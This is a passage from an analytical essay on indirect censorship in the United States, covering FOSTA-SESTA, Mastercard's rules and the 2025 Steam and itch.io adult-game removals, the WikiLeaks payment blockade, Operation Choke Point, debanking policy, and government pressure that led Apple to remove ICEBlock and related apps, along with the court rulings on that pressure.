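Supporters of the law had good reasons to focus on websites. In 2019, traffickers found buyers mainly through the internet in 390 of the 466 active federal trafficking cases where public records showed the method. Congress said in the Act that websites promoting prostitution had been "reckless" in allowing the sale of trafficking victims. It is hard to defend a rule under which a survivor could sue a trafficker but not a company that knowingly profited from the trafficker's ads.

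GAO's finding that nobody had won damages covers only lawsuits under the new prostitution offence. The Act also exempted the older right to sue from Section 230, and other plaintiffs used it to sue companies including Reddit, Twitter and Kik, a messaging service. Judges at first disagreed about what these plaintiffs had to prove, but by 2023 every court that had decided the question required actual knowledge, meaning that the company knew it was benefiting from trafficking. This makes the claims hard to win, and it should reduce the risk for companies that merely host many posts.

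The Justice Department also saw uses for the new offence. It carries a maximum sentence of 25 years, compared with the usual 5, 10 or 20 under the older laws, and it gives prosecutors a second charge in case the first fails.

The supporters' most interesting argument is that very few prosecutions might mean the law worked, because it frightened people out of the business. Critics therefore can't prove failure by counting cases. But we would also expect very few prosecutions if the law was unnecessary because prosecutors already had the charges they needed.

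To tell these apart, we would need to know whether trafficking fell. We can't infer that from counts of federal trafficking cases, because prosecutors had been bringing fewer of them since 2015 for other reasons. No national study has examined FOSTA-SESTA's effect on trafficking investigations or on sex workers' health and safety, according to a summary from Senator Warren's office of the *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*, a bill that would order such research. The moves abroad suggest that some site owners feared American prosecutors, although the seizure of Backpage may have frightened them more than FOSTA-SESTA did. Craigslist closed its dating ads out of a similar fear, so some of what supporters would count as deterrence is also over-removal.

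### What sex workers reported

Three surveys asked sex workers about the changes. All of them found harm, but none can show how much of it the Act caused.

Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers and their allies, ran the first study about eighteen months after the law took effect, and Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf report the results in *Erased* (2020). They received 98 responses to an online survey shared through Twitter and a New York coalition, and a partner group interviewed 38 people in western Massachusetts, most of whom worked on the street. According to Blunt and Wolf's journal summary, the great majority of participants were worse off financially and had more trouble screening clients and reaching other sex workers. The online sample left out anyone who had lost internet access, was about 70 percent white, and included at least 17 people living outside the United States. Blunt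 and Wolf acknowledge that they could not separate the law's effects from those of Backpage's closure, so they asked people to compare their lives before and after April 2018.

The second survey was run in the summer of 2022 by COYOTE RI, a Rhode Island group of current and former sex workers, trafficking survivors and allies. Of the 332 people who started it, 227 finished. According to Lane and Olanrewaju, 39 percent reported more physical and sexual assault after the Act, 11 percent had turned to street work, and 78 percent said the Act had made it harder to screen clients. The group recruited people through social media and by contacting escorts who advertised online. It excluded anyone who had not done sex work both before and after the Act passed in 2018. Many questions were directly about FOSTA's effects, so respondents had to judge for themselves what the law had caused, and people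 who already blamed it may have been more willing to answer.

In 2024, Majic, Ditmore and Li published a larger national survey of 440 sex workers. They had noticed that earlier studies generally used small samples and often gave few details of their methods. Almost 80 percent of their respondents had had accounts removed, according to Senator Warren's office. Within that group, people who were not white, were disabled, or were transgender or otherwise gender-expansive were more likely to lose income and become less safe, as Ditmore explains in CUNY SPH's *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (2024). The survey is better evidence of how platforms treat sex workers than of the Act's effects, because platforms delete sexual accounts for many reasons, as do payment companies when they close sex workers' accounts.

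An older survey is a reason to be cautious about blaming the Act. In 2014, four years before FOSTA-SESTA, federal authorities shut down MyRedbook, another site that sex workers used. Researchers then surveyed 44 sex workers in Sacramento County and found that many had gone back to working on the street, where they were raped, arrested or both. Closing a major site can therefore do this kind of harm without any new law, and the seizure of Backpage might explain much of what people reported after 2018. The surveys are still good evidence that losing these websites made many sex workers less safe, and Congress did not need to know how much each cause contributed to take that seriously.

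### The Woodhull case

In June 2018, the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive, Andrews and Koszyk sued to have FOSTA struck down. They argued that it was vague and punished a large amount of protected speech. Daphne Keller and lawyers from EFF worked on their case.

A trial judge dismissed the suit, ruling that the plaintiffs had no standing, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed that decision in 2020. The appeals court noted that "facilitate" in the Act might cover anything that made unlawful sex work easier, or might have its narrower criminal-law meaning of aiding and abetting a crime. Andrews ran a website where sex workers shared warnings and information about payment services, and the court thought she might be at risk under either reading.

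When the case returned to the appeals court, the court upheld the Act on 7 July 2023 but read it narrowly. Millett, writing for the court, relied on the words next to "facilitate" and on the phrase "the prostitution of another person", which points to helping a particular person's prostitution rather than discussing prostitution in general. She accepted that "facilitate" could be read more broadly, but reasoned that judges should avoid a reading that raises serious constitutional doubts when a reasonable alternative exists. On her reading, the offence does not cover general advocacy about prostitution, advice that helps sex workers avoid abuse, or the preservation of old web pages about it.

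The plaintiffs lost, but the court ruled that most of the speech they had feared for was legal. EFF called the ruling a significant improvement but said online intermediaries still faced uncertainty. Goldman (2023), in *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It*, wrote that the ruling does not make FOSTA a good law.

The ruling came more than five years after Craigslist closed its personals, and other appeals courts and state courts don't have to follow it. Even a helpful ruling may not bring lawful posts back. In the invented example, if a ruling cut the risk from each post by nine-tenths, the expected cost would fall from 10 dollars to one dollar. That is twice what the post earns, so a company would still lose money by hosting it.

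### How far this is repurposing

Most of the speech was lost because platforms removed more than the law required. Nobody has shown that the Act's sponsors wanted Craigslist to delete non-sexual ads, and the company had its own reasons to delete them.

It is harder to explain why a trafficking law covered prostitution at all. Since 2015, it had already been a federal crime to profit from advertising a person while knowing that someone was forcing that person to sell sex. The 2018 Act added some measures against trafficking, including the lawsuits and an offence that requires only recklessness about trafficking, but its basic offence concerns prostitution, whether or not a trafficker is involved.

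FOSTA-SESTA followed a long campaign. Majic, Ditmore and Li describe how feminists opposed to sex work and conservative religious figures, who treated trafficking and prostitution as one problem, influenced the main federal trafficking law in 2000. Many of them later made technology central to their argument. In Yandle's terms, this was a coalition of two kinds of Baptist, with no obvious bootlegger. Some supporters wanted to stop coercion and others wanted to end the sex trade, and a law against trafficking sites served both aims.

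FOSTA is a weak case of repurposing, however, and a weaker case of pretext. Fighting trafficking and fighting prostitution are closely related aims, since traffickers use the same websites as independent sex workers, and officials told GAO that the ads rarely if ever reveal coercion. A legislator could sincerely conclude that the only practical way to reach the trafficking ads was to go after sites that promote prostitution. Congress also stated this wider aim openly, in the first paragraph of its findings. The Justice Department told GAO that it investigates such sites only when there are also signs of trafficking. That policy is narrower than the Act, but websites can't rely on it because the next administration could change it and state prosecutors don't have to follow it.

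FOSTA-SESTA is much weaker evidence of partisan censorship. The Senate passed the bill by 97 votes to 2, and the companies did not sort posts by party. But some of the lost speech was political. The Woodhull foundation, which campaigns for sex workers, censored its own publications, and Human Rights Watch feared for its reports on how police treat sex workers. This could happen without any official disliking their opinions, because their work mentioned the same subject as the ads.

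## Card networks, banks and lawful content

Craigslist deleted its personal ads because Congress had changed the law. In July 2025 Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games, stopped selling many sexually explicit games even though they remained legal in the United States. Its owner, Valve, feared losing the ability to take payments.

### From the card network to the creator

When a player buys a game from an online shop with a Mastercard, the player's bank, called the *issuer*, sends the money to the shop's bank, the *acquirer*. Mastercard runs the network connecting the two banks and writes the rules both must follow. Many online shops use a *payment processor*, such as Stripe or PayPal, to deal with the acquirer for them. The shop keeps its share and pays the rest to whoever made the game.

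Mastercard's power over what a shop sells comes mostly from holding the shop's bank responsible for it. Rule 5.12.7 of its June 2025 rulebook (Mastercard, 2025) bans any transaction that is illegal, or that in Mastercard's "sole discretion" "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation or reflect negatively on the Marks", meaning its logos. One of the rule's examples is a product that is "patently offensive" and lacks serious artistic value, such as images of nonconsensual sex or bestiality. The example also includes "any other material that the Corporation deems unacceptable" to sell under its logo.

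Some of this wording resembles the US Supreme Court's obscenity test in *Miller v. California* (1973). But *Miller* also protects works with serious literary, political or scientific value, while Rule 5.12.7 counts only artistic value. Mastercard, rather than a court, decides whether the rule has been broken.

If an acquirer does not promptly stop a shop that Mastercard has complained about, Mastercard can audit the acquirer at the acquirer's expense and charge it $200,000 for each offending merchant. A lower rate of $2,500 a day applies only if the acquirer can prove that the practice began less than 80 days before the notice, and 80 days at that rate comes to $200,000. A bank that kept ten cents from each sale (an invented figure) would need two million sales to earn back one $200,000 penalty, so it has little reason to argue about whether a particular game is art.

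The shop has even more to lose. According to LegitScript, a company that checks merchants for the payment industry, acquirers can pass the fines on to the shop. An offending shop also goes into a database of merchants who lost their accounts in the past five years, which makes it hard to open a new account.

Companies below Mastercard in the payment chain can't be sure what its catch-all rule covers, so each has a reason to ban slightly more than the one above it. Mastercard's examples concern offensive material without artistic value. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reports that Stripe told itch.io, a small shop for independent games, that it could not support any "content designed for sexual gratification". Itch.io temporarily hid everything marked as adult, including games about trauma that contained no sex. Here a private contract led to over-removal, as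 the liability Congress created in FOSTA-SESTA had done before.

### The campaign against Steam and itch.io

The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game in which the player controls a man who rapes women in his family. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography and the sexualisation of girls, asked Steam to remove it. Supporters sent 3,463 emails and about 70,000 people signed a petition, according to *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam* by NCOSE, an American anti-pornography organisation that joined the campaign. The developer withdrew the game on 11 April 2025. Collective Shout said it had found almost 500 more Steam games tagged with rape or incest. Steam did not act on further emails, so on 26 May the group started writing to payment companies, which did not act either.

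On 11 July Collective Shout sent an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Discover and two smaller payment companies. The letter asked them to stop processing payments on gaming platforms that host games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. A company that complied would have stopped processing payments for every game on those platforms, including games without these themes.

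Four days later Steam banned content that "may violate the rules and standards set forth by Steam's payment processors" or by related card networks, banks and internet providers. Valve said that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam, 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports. Valve did not answer when the reporter asked where developers could read those standards.

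On 23 July itch.io removed all its adult games from search and browsing. Its notice, *Update on NSFW content* (2025), named Collective Shout's campaign and apologised for giving creators no warning. A follow-up on 28 July explained why itch.io had gone much further than Steam. Steam approves each game before selling it, so it could pick out particular ones, whereas anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million pages and did not trust its users' labels. Itch.io was also small and had "limited ability to 'push back'", and losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many of its creators.

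More than 20,000 titles disappeared from itch.io's search, according to the newsletter Game File, which Dodds cites in *Financial companies shouldn't be in this position*. People who owned the games kept them. On 31 July itch.io made the free adult games searchable again and said paid ones would return more slowly.

### Who made the decision

On 1 August Mastercard denied responsibility, stating in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game platform, and that it allowed "all lawful purchases". Valve replied, in a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, that Mastercard had communicated with processors and their banks but not with Valve directly, despite Valve's request. Valve said it had told the processors that its policy since 2018 was to try to distribute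 games that were legal, but they rejected this and "specifically cited" Rule 5.12.7.

The other companies blamed someone else or kept quiet. Stripe told itch.io that its banking partners were responsible and that card networks generally support adult content if the seller registers properly. Stripe told Aftermath, a games news site, "We do not support adult content." Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, said Visa had issued a "policy notice" against the site, and Visa did not respond when Dodds asked for comment. Beckers (2026) reported in *Directeur FTC keurt blokkade voor de aanschaf van bepaalde games af*, an article for a Belgian games site, that banks had forced Mastercard to act.

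Mastercard's denial and Valve's account can both be true, because a bank that fears a $200,000 penalty may ask the processor to act without Mastercard reviewing any game. But Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with Rule 5.12.7, which bans brand-damaging transactions as well as illegal ones, so some lawful sales must break it. In practice Mastercard tolerates a great deal of pornography. Two specialist processors, Verotel and CCBill, serve adult businesses and take the major cards. A shop with a nervous processor could use one of them instead, but it would still be subject to the network's own rule.

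Both sides claim more than the documents show. The rule was in the rulebook before the open letter, and Steam and itch.io both acted within two weeks of the letter and blamed payment companies. Nobody has published the messages between Mastercard, the banks and the processors, so we don't know whether Mastercard raised the games itself or its partners applied the rule out of caution. Itch.io says the campaign prompted its processors to act, whereas Valve said only that someone had recently notified it.

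### What the campaigners wanted and what else went

Collective Shout said it was acting to prevent violence against women. Caitlin Roper, its campaigns manager, told Dodds that the group objected to content promoting sexualised violence and never meant to target adult games generally or LGBT creators. NCOSE's account cites a study in which adolescents who consumed violent pornography were six times as likely to become sexually aggressive later, and an experiment in which men who played games with violence against women became more accepting of myths about rape. This evidence is relevant but indirect. The first study was not about games, and teenagers who are already aggressive may seek out violent pornography. The second measured only attitudes. The games on Steam were also for adults, though Roper said she could reach them without proving her age.

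The campaigners also had little idea how many games fitted their description. They based their figure of nearly 500 on tags that players assign, sometimes as a joke. A journalist at PC Gamer counted 456 removals on a tracking site, but the count included duplicates, add-ons and unrelated games. Roper did not answer when 404 Media asked whether anyone had played the games.

Most of the games that disappeared from Steam were explicitly about incest. The games hidden on itch.io were much more varied. Robert Yang, whose games explore gay history and male bodies, found out from social media that *Radiator 2* was no longer searchable. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's games department, said the hidden works included games by people describing abusive relationships or coming out.

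Some of the best-known games reported as casualties of the purge had been hidden for other reasons. Reporters said it had hidden *Mouthwashing*, an acclaimed horror game, but the game was unlisted because it didn't meet itch.io's ordinary listing criteria, and its developer apologised, according to Gameranx. *Consume Me*, a prize-winning game about a teenager's eating disorder, had been missing from search since 2018, according to a correction in PC Gamer's *Visa and Mastercard pressuring Itch.io and Valve does 'nothing to protect' women*. These two cases aren't evidence of the purge's effects, but creators could fairly complain that they had no way to tell whether a game was hidden because of payment restrictions or for a routine reason.

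Yang and others allege that Collective Shout and its allies acted in bad faith and that their real aim is to drive LGBTQ people out of public life. Some of the letter's signatories do have wider aims. Exodus Cry wants to end the sex industry, and NCOSE was formerly called Morality in Media. But they state these aims openly, and having them does not make the letter's request a pretext. Women at Collective Shout received rape and death threats after the removals, which also made it harder to discuss the campaign on its merits. In its account, NCOSE agrees with the critics on one point, that Steam's new rule is too vague.

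Payment companies had already forced Civitai and Tensor.Art, two sites for sharing AI models, to remove some adult content. People had used some of the Civitai models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which harms identifiable people in a way that a drawn character in a game does not. The same pressure worked against both kinds of content.

The affected games were still barred from Steam eight months after the purge, according to Beckers. In July 2025, Itch.io suspended Stripe payments for adult material "for the foreseeable future" and started looking for other processors.

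### WikiLeaks

The stated issue in the games dispute was sexual content, and the political losses were mostly a side effect. A payment blockade in 2010 hit a political publisher directly. On 28 November, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and several newspapers began releasing American diplomatic cables. Within ten days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, and Bank of America followed later in December.

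The companies relied on their own rules against illegal activity. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law, and prosecutors had not charged it. The newspapers that printed the same cables could still take card payments. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks or its founder, Julian Assange, on its sanctions list, the usual legal way of ordering American companies to stop dealing with someone.

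Officials had made their opposition to WikiLeaks clear. The day before the release, the State Department's legal adviser wrote to Assange's lawyer that holding the material was a continuing violation of American law. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, publicly urged companies to cut ties with WikiLeaks. A PayPal executive told a conference that the State Department had said the activity was illegal, then clarified that the department's letter had gone to WikiLeaks, not PayPal. WikiLeaks later said that papers from a European Commission inquiry recorded conversations between Mastercard and two members of Congress, including Lieberman. But no published document shows that the government instructed any payment company to act against WikiLeaks.

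The documented facts fit two explanations. Officials may have used companies to punish a publisher they could not easily prosecute, or cautious lawyers at four companies may have read the State Department's letter and decided that the customer was not worth the risk. The second explanation became a little more plausible when Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. In either case, WikiLeaks lost most of its income without a hearing. It said the blockade had cut its revenue by 95 percent, and in October 2011 it suspended publishing to raise money.

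Contract law provided a remedy. A company called DataCell collected card donations for WikiLeaks in Iceland until Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard, closed its account. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to reopen the account or pay a daily fine. The judges had to decide only whether Valitor had been entitled to end the contract, so they did not have to rule on press freedom or on anyone's motives.

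### Operation Choke Point

In 2013, the US Justice Department began using banks to pursue fraudulent companies that took money from people's accounts without proper permission. Fraudsters can easily dissolve such companies and start new ones, but every company needs a bank. The department therefore sent more than fifty subpoenas to banks and payment processors under a 1989 banking law, in an effort it called Operation Choke Point.

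The department accused the strategy's first target, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, of letting a processor use the payment system on behalf of fraudulent merchants and illegal lenders, despite warning signs such as unusually high rates of returned payments. In January 2014 the bank agreed to pay $1.2 million. The case is a fair example of the strategy at its best, because returned payments are evidence about a particular merchant, and a rule based on them does not depend on what the merchant sells.

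The trouble came from lists of whole industries. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, published a list of thirty kinds of merchant that it associated with high risk. The list included Ponzi schemes alongside firearms dealers, tobacco sellers, pornography and "racist materials". The last is a category of speech, most of which is legal in the United States. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014.

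Several bodies investigated, and they disagreed:

- **Republican staff of the House oversight committee (2014)** concluded that the department was trying to choke off lawful businesses it disliked. They published a department memo accepting that banks might drop legitimate lenders and leaving it to those lenders to win the banks back. They also published emails in which FDIC officials expressed contempt for payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans.
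- **The Justice Department's own ethics office (2015)** found no professional misconduct and said that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders.
- **The FDIC's inspector general (2015)** found that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation and had not used its list to target banks. But some bank executives had come to believe that the FDIC discouraged business with the merchants on the list, above all payday lenders.

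Each finding has a weakness. The House staff worked for the administration's political opponents, and the ethics office belonged to the department it was judging. The emails are strong evidence of hostility to payday lending, and the memo shows that officials went ahead despite foreseeing the harm to lawful lenders. This is a serious criticism, but it does not prove that the fraud cases were a pretext, since the fraud was real. The evidence about gun dealers is weaker. Some lost their bank accounts, but their trade being on a list does not show why a particular bank closed an account.

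The Justice Department announced in 2017 that Operation Choke Point was over. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit brought by payday lenders and stated that its staff must not use threats or undue pressure to make banks drop customers.

### The fair-banking order

American bank examiners used to consider *reputation risk*, the chance that bad publicity about a customer would hurt the bank. The idea is similar to the brand-damage clause in Mastercard's rule and can be interpreted just as broadly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, dropped it from examinations in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve did the same in June. In October the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a binding rule that would stop their staff from punishing a bank over reputation risk or encouraging it to close accounts because of a customer's political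 or religious views or lawful speech (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*).

President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, goes further than the proposed rule on reputation risk, which takes a vague power away from officials. The order gives officials a new power over banks' choices by telling regulators to find and penalise banks that have engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking". This means refusing financial services because of a customer's politics or religion, or because of a lawful business that the bank disfavours for political reasons. The order cites Operation Choke Point as an example of what went wrong.

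In September 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, said it would consider a bank's record on debanking when the bank applied for a licence. In December it reported that nine large banks had policies restricting certain lawful industries or requiring extra approval for them, including coal, firearms, adult entertainment and political parties. The finding concerns the banks' policies, and a customer who needed extra approval was not necessarily refused. The OCC was still reviewing thousands of complaints to see whether banks had closed accounts over politics or religion. American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reports that the banks have vehemently denied doing so illegally.

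In March 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, extended the campaign to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. He warned them that refusing customers over political or religious views might be an unfair or deceptive practice. Stripe's terms promise not to discriminate by political viewpoint, and it had stopped processing payments for Trump's campaign after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Ferguson also warned Visa and Mastercard not to "turn a blind eye" when their member banks drop customers. Banking Dive reported that the FTC cited no specific infractions and had only two of its usual five members, after Trump had fired Democratic commissioners.

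Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. Two card networks dominate online payment, and a person who loses access to both can't easily find an alternative. Banks also answer to regulators, so a bank's refusal to serve a customer may reflect what an official wants, as the payday lenders complained. A rule protecting customers of every political view is also neutral on its face.

The main objection is that officials who can punish a refusal can use that power politically too. Ferguson announced the letters with a post saying "They did this to President Trump", and Trump had complained of banks turning him away shortly before he signed the order. If a Democratic president's appointee wrote similar letters on behalf of that president's campaign, many supporters of Ferguson's letters would call it political control. Banks also have good reasons to drop customers. Phillips and colleagues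 imagine a bank that wants to drop an adult entertainment company because it suspects trafficking, but hesitates because a regulator might call the decision political. The law often forbids the bank to tell the customer about its suspicions, so its real reason may look like an excuse.

The order's effect on the games is doubtful. Beckers hoped the FTC's letters might let Valve sell them again, though he thought Ferguson was mainly defending right-wing conservatives. The letters concern political and religious views, and the order covers a lawful business only if the bank dislikes it for political reasons. Neither requires Mastercard to change Rule 5.12.7, so a bank that thinks a sex game is simply bad for the brand can keep refusing it.

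## App stores and informal government demands

Apple lets people in the United States install iPhone apps only from its own App Store. An American developer whose app Apple refuses to carry therefore has no other store there to switch to, unlike a shop that loses its payment processor. Users can get around the restriction only by "jailbreaking" their phones, which works on some older models but weakens security and can stop banking apps from running. The European Union requires Apple to allow some rival stores, but no American law does.

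When Apple removes an app from its store, the app stays on the phones that already have it. But the developer can no longer send updates or security fixes, and users lose the app when they replace their phones. Joshua Aaron, who made ICEBlock, lost his own copy this way, according to EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit against the officials who wanted the app removed.

Apple judges apps against its App Review Guidelines, some of which are very broad. Guideline 1.1 bans "objectionable content", including anything "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy". Guideline 1.1.1 lists as an example "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" about religions, races or "other targeted groups", especially if it is likely to harm or humiliate someone. American courts would almost certainly strike down a law written like this, but Apple is a private company and may enforce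 its guidelines as it likes. An official who dislikes a lawful app can therefore get it removed without a law, by convincing Apple that the app breaks a guideline or by making refusal look dangerous. Apple can then announce the removal as its own safety decision.

### Removals before ICEBlock

During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, people used an app called HKmap.live to mark where the police were. Apple approved the app in October and removed it within days, after a Chinese state newspaper condemned it. Apple said the Hong Kong police had confirmed that people were using the app to ambush officers, and that criminals were using it to find areas without police.

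In September 2021 Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, on the first day of voting in a parliamentary election. The app told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. The Russian government said the app was illegal because a court had declared Navalny's organisations "extremist".

Apple also removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017, because Chinese rules required VPN providers to hold a government licence. It removed 25 more from its Russian store in 2024, after the regulator Roskomnadzor said they gave access to banned material. In both cases Apple could cite a law, however repressive, but in Hong Kong it relied on what the police had told it about safety. The Hong Kong case is therefore the closest to ICEBlock.

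According to EFF's complaint, Apple reported removing more than 1,700 apps in 2024 at the request of foreign governments and has never reported removing one at the request of the American government. The complaint says ICEBlock appears to be the first American app that Apple removed to satisfy American officials. But *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025) describes an earlier case. In 2011 a group of Democratic senators asked Apple to remove apps that showed drivers where police were checking for drunk driving. Apple at first called the apps a "net positive" for public safety, but banned them after senators criticised the company at a hearing. Tsai, a software developer, concludes that Apple generally removes apps that governments dislike, even when they are legal.

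### ICEBlock

ICEBlock let users mark on a map where they had seen immigration agents, and it alerted other users within five miles. Each report expired after a few hours. Users needed no account, could report only places within five miles of where they were, and could not post photographs or videos. Aaron modelled the app on the speed-trap warnings in Waze and Apple Maps, and told Apple so. Apple first rejected the app, then questioned Aaron for about five weeks, with company lawyers on some of the calls, and approved it in April 2025.

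The app had about 20,000 users when CNN reported on it on 30 June 2025. The same day Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, said that CNN was inviting violence against his agents. The next day Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, said her department was looking into prosecuting CNN for "actively encouraging people to avoid law enforcement activities". The criticism seems to have helped the app, which climbed the App Store charts in July (Welch and Strohm, 2025, *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging*). Apple took no action against it for three months, and by October it had about 1.14 million users.

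Officials said that the gunman who attacked the ICE building in Dallas on 24 September had searched for apps that tracked ICE agents, according to CBS News' *Apple removes app that tracks ICE agents from its App Store*. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had "reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had complied. She said the app was designed to put agents at risk "just for doing their jobs".

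Apple wrote to Aaron that day that information from law enforcement showed the app violated guideline 1.1.1. It said the app's purpose was to provide officers' locations, which "can be used to harm such officers individually or as a group". Aaron replied that he had not changed the app since Apple's lawyers approved it. Apple repeated its explanation the next day, without describing the information or naming the agency that supplied it.

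EFF's complaint objects that the guideline refers to apps "likely" to cause harm, while Apple considered only whether people could use the app to cause harm. The difference is important, because people could use almost any map to harm someone. But the complaint overstates the guideline, which bars defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content, "particularly" if harm is likely, so likely harm is not a strict requirement. Apple's greater difficulty is showing that the app's content fits that description, since a pin on a map is not obviously mean-spirited. It also isn't clear that the guideline's "targeted groups" were meant to include a police force.

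On 7 October, Bondi again took credit for ICEBlock's removal, telling a Senate committee, "We fought- well we spoke with Apple and Google" to get it taken down. Google never carried ICEBlock, which had no Android version, but it removed similar apps. Bondi also told the senators that people had posted where ICE officers lived, which Aaron's lawyers say is false.

### Eyes Up and the Chicago group

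Apple removed other apps in the same sweep, including Eyes Up, the video archive. According to FIRE's *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al*., users uploaded recordings, which the app's creator, Mark Hodges, and his moderators reviewed before placing them on a map of the United States. Apple had examined and approved the app in August 2025, when many of the videos were already on the Eyes Up website.

Apple again cited guideline 1.1.1 and information from law enforcement when it removed Eyes Up. But Novaknown's *Apple’s ICE App Sweep Also Removed a Video Archive* (2026) points out that the app did not show officers' current locations. Its videos of past events would be little help to someone planning an ambush, but they do show how agents behave. In one, The Indiana Lawyer reports, an officer shoots a protesting pastor in the head with a pepper ball.

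Later that month Facebook disabled a group called ICE Sightings – Chicagoland. Kassandra Rosado had started it in January 2025 after seeing fewer people at the community events where she sold her jewellery. The group grew to nearly 100,000 members after ICE began a large operation in Chicago that September. Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist, publicly drew Bondi's and Noem's attention to the group, and both officials then claimed credit for its removal.

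### What the courts require

Aaron, Hodges and Rosado had to show that the government, and not just Apple or Facebook, was responsible for the removals. The law on this question began with another safety rationale, protecting children from obscene books. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for minors. The commission could not punish anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done. One large distributor stopped selling the listed books, although many were not legally obscene.

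In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. It looked at how the notices worked in practice and found a system of informal censorship. The Court wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) set out the modern test. Maria Vullo was New York's financial regulator in 2018, when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also publicly urged banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risk" of dealing with the NRA. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could sue.

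Under *Vullo*, a plaintiff must plausibly allege that an official, aiming to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech, did something that one could reasonably take as a threat of government action. Judges can consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Officials may still criticise a speaker harshly and try to persuade companies to act. Some of the insurance at issue in *Vullo* did break New York law, but the Court said that this did not excuse using enforcement to silence the NRA, so an official with a sincere and even well-founded concern can still lose.

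Proving causation is often harder than proving a threat. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's requests that platforms remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. A trial judge in Louisiana ruled for them in 2023, saying the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech" in American history. Masnick, a harsh critic of the ruling who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, notes that the judge treated an angry email to Instagram as evidence of coercion, although the email was about the president's own account failing to gain followers. An appeals court cut back most of the judge's order, and the Supreme Court threw out the rest by six votes to three.

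The justices in *Murthy* ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so they did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to remove false claims about Covid-19 and had started doing so before many of the officials' messages, so the plaintiffs could not tie particular removals to particular officials. Because they wanted an order limiting the officials' future conduct, they also had to show that the same officials were likely to harm them again. Most plaintiffs in such cases have failed.

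### The Chicago ruling

Rosado and Hodges sued Bondi and Noem in Chicago in February 2026. On 17 April Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that they were likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his reasoning.

Alonso found that the removals were traceable to the officials, based on evidence that was missing in *Murthy*. Facebook and Apple had both reviewed and accepted the content, but they reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them. The officials then publicly took credit.

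On coercion, Alonso found that the officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and had hinted at prosecution. Noem had written that platforms like Facebook must be proactive in stopping the "doxxing" of agents (publishing personal details that expose them to harassment), and that the government would prosecute people who doxxed them. Bondi, after mentioning that Apple and Google had taken the apps down, had said that the department was "not going to stop at just arresting the violent criminals". Alonso accepted that these statements might not be direct threats to the companies but called them "intimations of a threat", which was enough under *Bantam Books*.

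This is the weakest step in his reasoning. Both remarks can be read as warnings to the people who post, and Bondi made hers on 8 October, several days after Apple removed Eyes Up, so it could show that the pressure was continuing but could not have caused the removal. The officials' threats against Aaron and CNN are better evidence of what Apple might have feared, because they began on 30 June, before the removal. Bondi's statement about her demand also named only ICEBlock, so Alonso had to infer that the same pressure had led Apple to remove Eyes Up. The inference is reasonable because Apple removed the two apps within about a day of each other and gave the same reason.

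The two sides could not agree on the wording of the injunction. In May Alonso based it on an order from *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. In the 2015 case, an appeals court ordered a Chicago-area sheriff to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off Backpage, a sex-advertising site.

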